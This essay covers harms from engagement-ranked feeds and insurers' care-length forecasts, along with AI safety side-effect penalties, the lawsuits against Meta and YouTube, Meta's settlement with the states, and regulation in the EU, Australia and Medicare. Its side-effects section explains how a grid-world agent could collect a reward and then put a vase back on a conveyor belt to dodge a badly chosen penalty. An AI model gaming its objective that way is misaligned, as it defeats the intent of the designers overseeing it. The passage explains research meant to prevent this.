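*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) suggests that hiding toxic content can worsen users' mental health. The researchers gave 664 desktop users a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen part of the group, hid every post or comment that scored above 0.33 for toxicity. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people with the filter. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

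Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The filter hid rude posts from friends, which also kept people from seeing what their friends were arguing about. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no effect on mental health, so a shorter feed alone does not explain the harm.

The working paper needs a larger replication, especially because the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had many more participants, found no change in wellbeing. That trial mostly moved or replaced posts and did not hide every post above a toxicity threshold, so the results do not directly conflict. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them.

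A company could instead apply a limit to each recommendation. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose this for apps that suggest places to visit, where a highly rated restaurant may not be worth the drive. Their system picks the highest-scoring option $k$ among those that satisfy

$$\Pr(U_k \ge 0) \ge \alpha$$

where $U_k$ is the user's benefit from the trip minus its cost, and $\alpha$ is the confidence the system needs before it makes a suggestion. If nothing qualifies, it suggests nothing. A feed with this rule would come to an end when no remaining post was likely to be worth the user's time. So far Uğurel and Yabe have studied the idea only with simulated travellers, and a real feed would still need a good estimate of $U_k$.

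### General penalties on side effects

A guardrail works only if someone has thought of the harm in advance. Some AI safety researchers have therefore tried to penalise large changes in general, without listing the harmful ones.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It measures how many situations the agent has made harder to reach:

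$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states, $s_t$ is the current state, and $s'_t$ is a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. $R(x; s)$ is 1 if $x$ is the same state as $s$, smaller if reaching $s$ from $x$ takes many steps, and 0 if $s$ can't be reached from $x$. The agent's reward falls by $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

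In one small grid world, a box blocks the agent's path. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can move it again, while a longer route leaves it movable. Suppose the quick route puts 40 of 100 equally reachable arrangements permanently out of reach, so $d$ is roughly 0.4, and the long route loses two extra points. If the penalty applies once and $\beta$ is 10, the quick route loses four points, so the agent takes the long route. If $\beta$ is 3, the penalty is only 1.2 points, and the agent traps the box. The designer doesn't have to write a rule about boxes, but still has to set the strength of the penalty correctly.

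The baseline used to measure side effects matters as much. In another grid world, a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards destruction, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment* fixes this, because a vase already off the belt stays safe if the agent does nothing, and putting it back is therefore penalised.

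Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes this step-by-step comparison with the agent's ability to achieve other goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i$ is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal $i$ afterwards. These goals can be random. An agent that smashes things usually changes what it could do later, so it receives a penalty even if none of its goals involves those things. The method avoided side effects in several grid worlds, and in 2020 the researchers found that a single random goal could prevent many side effects in a more complex game with growing and moving patterns.

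These results are hard to apply to people. A box can be moved back to its old position, but someone who has read a post cannot unread it, so almost everything a feed does is strictly irreversible. Many large changes are also good, as when a patient learns to walk again. Attainable utility preservation has a further problem, which is that it protects the agent's own abilities. A feed that makes a teenager miserable may be just as able to pursue its other goals afterwards, and it then receives no penalty.

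Choosing the baseline, or what counts as "doing nothing", is a moral decision as well as a technical one. For an insurer, it could mean continuing to pay for a nursing home or letting the current approval run out. The penalty discourages ending a stay in the first case and extending one in the second. For a feed, the baseline could be chronological order, last year's ranking, or no app at all. Carroll and colleagues penalised shifts in simulated users' tastes and suggested treating as safe the changes that would occur without the system's interference. But for a person who has used feeds since she was 12, there is no record of how her tastes would have changed without them.

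### Redesigning predictions of care

An insurer could make a length-of-stay forecast less dangerous without making it more accurate. The easiest change, suggested earlier, is to give a range instead of a single date. Analysts could check later records to see whether a range meant to cover 80% of patients contains about 80% of the stays they needed. The range should be based on stays that ended for clinical reasons, not because cover ran out. This change is still a proposal for nursing-home cover.

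If the insurer must commit to one date, it can count a day cut too early as a larger error than a day paid for unnecessarily. Let $k_e$ be the cost of each needed day that the patient loses and $k_l$ the cost of each unneeded day. The best date $c$ is then the earliest one for which

$$P(N \le c) \;\ge\; \frac{k_e}{k_e + k_l}$$

where $N$ is the number of days the patient needs. If the two errors cost the same, this is the median. The table applies the rule to the five patients from the earlier example, who need 10, 14, 17, 20 and 29 days. It assumes that each stays until the fixed date and that an unneeded day costs $400.

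| End date for everyone | Needed days lost | Unneeded days | Total cost if a lost day counts as $400 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 17 | 15 | 10 | **$10,000** | $19,000 | $34,000 |
| Day 18 (the average) | 13 | 13 | $10,400 | $18,200 | $31,200 |
| Day 20 | 9 | 19 | $11,200 | **$16,600** | $25,600 |
| Day 29 | 0 | 55 | $22,000 | $22,000 | **$22,000** |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. The best date moves from day 17 to day 29 with the same patients and the same forecast, because it depends on what a lost day is worth to the patient, which the insurer's accounts do not record. An insurer that counted only its own spending would set $k_e$ near zero and stop at once. Even the best fixed date is much worse than examining each patient, which could in principle avoid both kinds of error. The calculation is therefore most useful for deciding when to re-examine a patient,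 and insurers could test it on old records before using it on patients.

Random audits would help to set these costs and reach people who never appeal. Clinicians would review a random sample of unappealed denials without seeing the forecast or the original decision. If they checked 400 and found 13% wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 10% and 16%. Including some approvals would also show how often the insurer pays for care that patients don't need, and would stop reviewers from assuming every file was a denial.

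The health department's inspector general has already done something similar, sampling denials from 2019 and finding the 13% error rate mentioned earlier. Regular audits of nursing-home cut-offs would go further and could also change the insurer's calculation. If auditors checked 5% of the cases that patients had not won on appeal and caught every mistake, the extra cost per case needed to make early cut-offs unprofitable would fall from the $2.2 million calculated earlier at the lawsuit's alleged appeal rates to about $73,000. But the audits would have to be quick, because a patient who has already gone home cannot use the days she should have had.

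Better forecasts and audits won't achieve much if staff still have to match the forecast. An insurer could take length of stay out of case managers' performance reviews, and show them the prediction only after they record their own judgement of when the patient can leave. It could still budget from the predicted total across all patients. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for flat fees supports removing the target.

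If NaviHealth dropped its target, some stays would probably lengthen, and managers could bring the pressure back informally. The company could measure both effects by dropping the target in half its regions for six months and comparing how long patients stayed, how many returned to hospital, and how many could dress and walk without help a month later.

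## Lawsuits, settlements and regulation

Many of these repairs would cost money, and a company that profits from its current design has little reason to make them without pressure from lawsuits or regulation. In March 2026 Meta lost two jury trials over harm to young people, and in August it agreed to pay nearly every US state and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Europe and Australia have relied on legislation. US health insurers must follow federal and state rules on how they use predictions.

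### Suing over design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. For example, a family whose daughter fell ill after seeing hundreds of posts about dieting generally cannot sue the platform for carrying them. For decades, this made it difficult to bring any case about social media harm to trial.

Lawyers for young users got round the shield by suing over the parts of the apps the companies had built themselves. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that they compared infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters to a "digital casino", and argued that the apps were defective products. On 5 November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court refused the companies' requests to throw out the claims. She held that users can sue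 over a platform's design if it exposes them to harmful content, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ZDNet Korea's *美 법원 "SNS 청소년 중독 소송, 정식 재판 간다"* (2025).

Design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed hooks people only if it has content. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the companies' lawyers often objected during the first trial that questions were straying into content. Ranking is especially hard to classify, because a formula that picks posts is part of the app's design and also decides which content people see. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 covers it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the court in New York held that Section 230 covered Facebook's recommendations, while in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations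 were the company's own speech and were not covered.

A lawyer who wants the safer argument therefore has reason to challenge infinite scroll and autoplay and say less about the ranking score. A plaintiff could win without proving what the feed maximises.

### The K.G.M. verdict

K.G.M., a 20-year-old from Chico, California, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants. The jury had to decide whether her compulsive use of their apps was a "substantial factor" in her mental health problems, rather than whether the companies had created those problems. It also had to decide whether the apps' defective design had directly caused her distress.

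An illness can have several substantial factors, so the jurors could accept the evidence of abuse at home and still find against the companies. The defence also stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, during which they told the judge they were struggling to agree about one of the defendants.

CBS News reports that on 25 March 2026 the jury found, in a verdict that was not unanimous, that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms. It also found that both companies knew of possible harm to minors and failed to warn users adequately. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and, because it found "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total is 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

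The award is small for companies of this size, though one juror said, "We wanted them to feel it." Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Meta spent $9.89 billion on child safety lawsuit settlement*, or $4.2 million about every nine minutes. K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, had shown the jurors a jar of M&Ms in which each sweet stood for a billion dollars of the companies' worth. He told reporters afterwards that he would have expected a bigger award, the public radio station KIOS reports.

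In early June, Judge Kuhl denied the companies' motions to set aside the verdict or hold a new trial (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta has filed a notice of appeal, and YouTube has said it will appeal too. K.G.M.'s case was a test case for about 2,000 related lawsuits, so the outcome on appeal will matter far more to the companies than the $6 million award.

### New Mexico's two cases

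New Mexico sued Meta over child safety under the state's consumer protection laws. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million, finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and had failed to protect young users from child predators. Because predators can use private messages, this case is less relevant to engagement ranking than K.G.M.'s. Meta disagrees with the verdict and has said it will appeal.

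In a second phase, due in May, a judge was to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and whether it should pay more to address the harm. Attorney General Raúl Torrez also planned to ask the court to order safety changes to the apps. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, puts New Mexico's winnings at $1 billion. He attributes them to a separate trial and does not explain how they relate to the $375 million, so the larger figure should count as unconfirmed.

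New Mexico also won a separate, much bigger case against Meta. In October 2026 a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Meta says it will appeal. Adding this penalty to the child-safety award would greatly overstate what courts have ordered the company to pay for harming teenagers.

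### Later cases in Los Angeles

Only one Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies.

The trial due in autumn 2026 concerned S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. They said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine, and they blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. two days after jury selection began, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled with both on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

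Lanier, who represented them, said he believed "this jury" would have found the companies' conduct reprehensible, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). But Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the lawyers were still choosing the jury. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

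The settlement sums are confidential. Morris cites anonymous sources who told Bloomberg that Meta paid two teenagers $7 million in total and that other settlements ranged from $2 million to $2.5 million. Around 9,800 cases are pending against the four companies, including about 2,000 from school districts. If the other 7,800 each settled for $2 million, the companies would pay $15.6 billion. The real total would probably be lower, because companies have the most reason to pay well when a case is about to reach a jury.

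Settlements pay plaintiffs quickly but keep the companies' documents out of open court. K.G.M.'s verdict alone cannot show how often juries would find that an app had harmed a teenager.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' joint case against Meta went to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The states alleged that the company had designed features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data on children under 13. On 26 August Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the agreement the same day. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability.

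New Mexico, Texas and Florida are missing from the list of participating states in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). New Mexico had its own cases, and Texas made a separate agreement. Florida refused to join, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts" and promised to take Meta to trial.

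Reports of the sum range from $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments in the agreement itself:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Separate complaints about Facebook data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| **Least that Meta will pay** | **$12.19 billion** |
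| Ten conditional instalments | $5.02 billion |
| **Most that Meta will pay** | **$17.21 billion** |

This is close to the "up to $17.1 billion" given in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Meta's figure of about $18 billion probably includes the Texas agreement, since *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) gives that total for the two agreements together.

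Meta owes the conditional instalments only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar time limits, and if the most profitable of them also owe the states comparable sums. It would therefore pay more if its rivals joined, yet Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta has a commercial reason to want this, because a teenager whom Instagram locks out after two hours can open TikTok, which then gains the advertising that Instagram loses.

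### What the design changes alter

The changes apply to users under 18, and only a parent can loosen the main limits. The California Attorney General's Office and PPC Land describe the changes in detail.

| Change | Main terms | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook together | Exposure |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | Exposure |
| Notifications | Off from 10 pm to 7 am and during school hours, with some exceptions | Exposure |
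| Pauses | After 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Exposure |
| Autoplay | An easily found setting to turn it off, which parents can enforce | Exposure |
| Non-personalised feed | Option of a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows | Ranking, for those who choose it |
| Likes | Counts hidden by default | Social comparison |
| Beauty filters | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Social comparison |
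| Reports of harmful content | Meta must answer 90% within six hours | Content, after someone has seen it |
| Content safety measures | Meta must maintain, review and improve its existing ones | Possibly which posts can appear |
| Age checks | Annual outside testing, with limits on errors | Who gets the other protections |
| Independent auditor | Regular reports and direct access to the attorneys general | Disclosure |

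No item on this list sets a new objective for the default feed. The non-personalised feed comes closest, because it removes the ranking score. Meta must offer it within ten days of identifying a new teenage account, then every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect either answer, but a teenager who ignores the offer keeps the personalised feed. The effect will depend on how many teenagers switch, and those who do may already be the ones most worried about their use.

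The two-hour limit could take three hours a day from someone who spends five on Instagram, but it would not affect someone who spends 40 minutes. Surveys link depression mostly with heavy use, so heavy users are a plausible group to limit. But in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who left Instagram did not measurably reduce their phone time, which suggests that many of the lost hours will go to other apps.

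Ranking still determines what a teenager sees within the two hours. The dozen or so harmful posts a day that Molly Russell interacted with would easily fit in that time. The limit could protect time for sleep and homework far more reliably than it could prevent a narrow and harmful feed.

Time spent on messages, and on videos of at least 22 minutes, does not count towards the limit. Videos padded with silence or still images do not qualify for this exemption, evidently because the negotiators expected someone to exploit it. Meta may not suggest a long video or another of its apps to a teenager who has just run out of time. It can still promote long videos earlier in the day, and would gain from doing so.

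If Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, the night block will run from 10 pm to 7 am and the daily limit will tighten. California's announcement describes the new limit as one hour. PPC Land gives the full terms as one hour per app and two hours across Meta's apps, so a teenager who uses both Instagram and Facebook would still have two hours.

All of this depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. After a year, a commercially available age check may wrongly class up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and up to 3% of those aged 13 to 15. These teenagers could escape the limits without trying. Users who give an adult age but haven't passed an age check within 14 days of opening an account get the teenage version by default.

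Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option, and longer for the age checks, so evidence on their effects will take time. The auditor will receive yearly data on how the pauses perform. If Meta introduced them for randomly chosen teenagers first, the same data could show whether the pauses reduce use or only annoy people.

Campaigners have criticised the agreement for leaving Meta's advertising business and data practices alone. In Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp argues that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and that young people's attention is "the inventory it sells". EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) criticises the data practices behind the apps and notes that private and school-district lawsuits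 continue. The states also seem to think more is needed, as nearly every state attorney general urged Congress in November to pass further protections for minors (Aaro, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*, 2026).

### Europe and Australia

The European Union's Digital Services Act deals with ranking more directly. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors and mental wellbeing, and reduce them, changing their recommender systems if necessary. They must also offer every user a feed that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $15.5 billion if its reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is annualised, which is more than the guaranteed part of its US settlement.

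In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke the law, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok would have to add effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. PPC Land also reports preliminary findings of 10 July on addictive design, again covering infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, and findings of 29 April that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13. A company can still reply or offer changes at this stage, so preliminary findings put pressure on a platform before any final ruling.

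Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Courts can fine companies up to A$49.5 million for failing to do so, but children and parents face no penalty.

In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how children are doing. One child may have had several accounts, and another may have opened a new one with a false birth date. Children can also still watch some public videos without logging in.

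Under the law, a 14-year-old loses access to social media along with her friends, which avoids a problem with experiments that take one teenager off at a time. Researchers could compare the sleep and mood of teenagers just under 16 with those of teenagers just over 16, who differ little apart from their right to an account. The comparison might understate the effect, since 16-year-olds may also use their accounts less once their younger friends have gone. Like other studies of access, it also could not isolate the effect of ranking.

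### Rules for insurers' algorithms

Since January 2024 a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide what care is medically necessary from the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. They must also apply traditional Medicare's criteria for cover. In guidance to insurers that February, the agency that runs Medicare gave the example of a nursing-home stay. An insurer may use software to predict the length of the stay, but it cannot end cover based on the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient before sending notice that cover will end.

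The rule addresses cases like that of Frances Walter, whose insurer used a forecast to justify ending her cover in 2019. Today the insurer would have to show from her own records that she no longer needed the care. The insurer could still set staff a target for total days of care, because the rule governs the reasons for each decision, not how managers judge employees.

The agency can audit insurers, fine them, stop them from enrolling new members or end their contracts. Patients mostly have to rely on Medicare's appeals, which few of them use. A file with a doctor's signature and a paragraph about the patient looks compliant to auditors even if the forecast decided the outcome. They would learn more by checking how often medical directors extend coverage past the predicted date, and whether those who rarely do so also lose more appeals.

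The inspector general's figures for admissions come from June 2024, five months after the rule took effect. Insurers were still reversing 95% of appealed nursing-home denials, which shows that they continued to issue many denials they would not defend on appeal. The figures don't show that anyone broke the rule or that software made the decisions.

Several states have passed their own laws. California's law, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary, and it bars software from basing its recommendation solely on data about groups of patients. State regulators enforce the law and can inspect the software. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to personally review each such denial and use independent judgement.

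Arizona's wording would matter in a case like the one against Cigna, whose doctors allegedly signed denials without opening the patients' files. A law that required only a clinician's signature would permit that. But federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, so these protections generally don't cover patients in plans that use nH Predict. The families' surviving claims in *Lokken* rest on the insurer's promises about who would make coverage decisions.

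### What each measure does to the incentive

These measures affect a company's reasons for acting in different ways. Let $e$ be the amount of a profitable but harmful practice, such as late-night minutes on an app or needed days of care that an insurer refuses. The company's profit from it is roughly

$$\Pi(e) = v\,e - p\,D(e) - S$$

where $v$ is the gain from each unit, $D(e)$ is the harm in dollars, $p$ is the share of that harm the company expects to pay for, and $S$ is a fixed penalty for past conduct. The company does best by continuing until

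$$v = p\,D'(e)$$

The fixed penalty $S$ has dropped out, so it lowers the company's profit without changing its best choice. For example, suppose each unit earns $4, the harm is $e^2/2$, and the company at first pays for a tenth of the harm.

| Measure | What changes | Amount of the practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $v = 4$, $p = 0.1$ | 40 |
| Fixed penalty for the past | $S$ rises | 40 |
| Damages for half the harm | $p$ rises to 0.5 | 8 |
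| Design duty | $e$ may not exceed 20 | 20 |
| Payment rule that halves the gain | $v$ falls to 2 | 20 |
| Disclosure that nobody acts on | Nothing | 40 |

If the company paid for all the harm, it would stop at 4.

The states' guaranteed payments work mostly like $S$. Meta's charge for the settlement cut its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 by about 43%, but the instalments don't depend on how much time teenagers spend on Instagram next year. They change Meta's behaviour only if the company concludes that it will have to pay again for future harm, which would raise $p$.

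Damages for individual harm can raise $p$ directly, and they leave the company free to find the cheapest repair, which may be a change to its ranking that no outsider would have thought of. But they take years to win. K.G.M. started using YouTube at six, sued in 2023 and won in 2026, and the appeals are not over. And if courts let plaintiffs recover only for scrolling and autoplay, damages will give companies a reason to change those features but not harmful ranking.

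A design duty such as the two-hour limit works even when nobody can prove who was harmed. But like any guardrail, it lets the company keep earning $v$ wherever it doesn't apply, such as on long videos, which are exempt. The insurers' duty to examine each patient has a similar gap, because a case manager can satisfy it on paper and still have a reason to choose the earlier date.

Medicare could weaken the motive to end care early by forbidding insurers to pay contractors a share of the savings from shorter stays and requiring a flat fee for each case reviewed. The insurer would still save $400 for each day it refused, but the contractor would have less reason to look for days to refuse. Medicare's WISeR pilot instead lets review companies keep part of the savings. None of the measures described here for feeds changes how much an extra minute of a teenager's attention is worth to an advertiser.

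Disclosure only has an effect if someone acts on it. Published denial rates could lead Medicare to audit the worst insurers, and an auditor's report on Meta could lead the attorneys general to return to court. Either would raise $p$. But a company may stop doing research that mainly produces evidence against it, so outsiders need the power to demand the underlying data.
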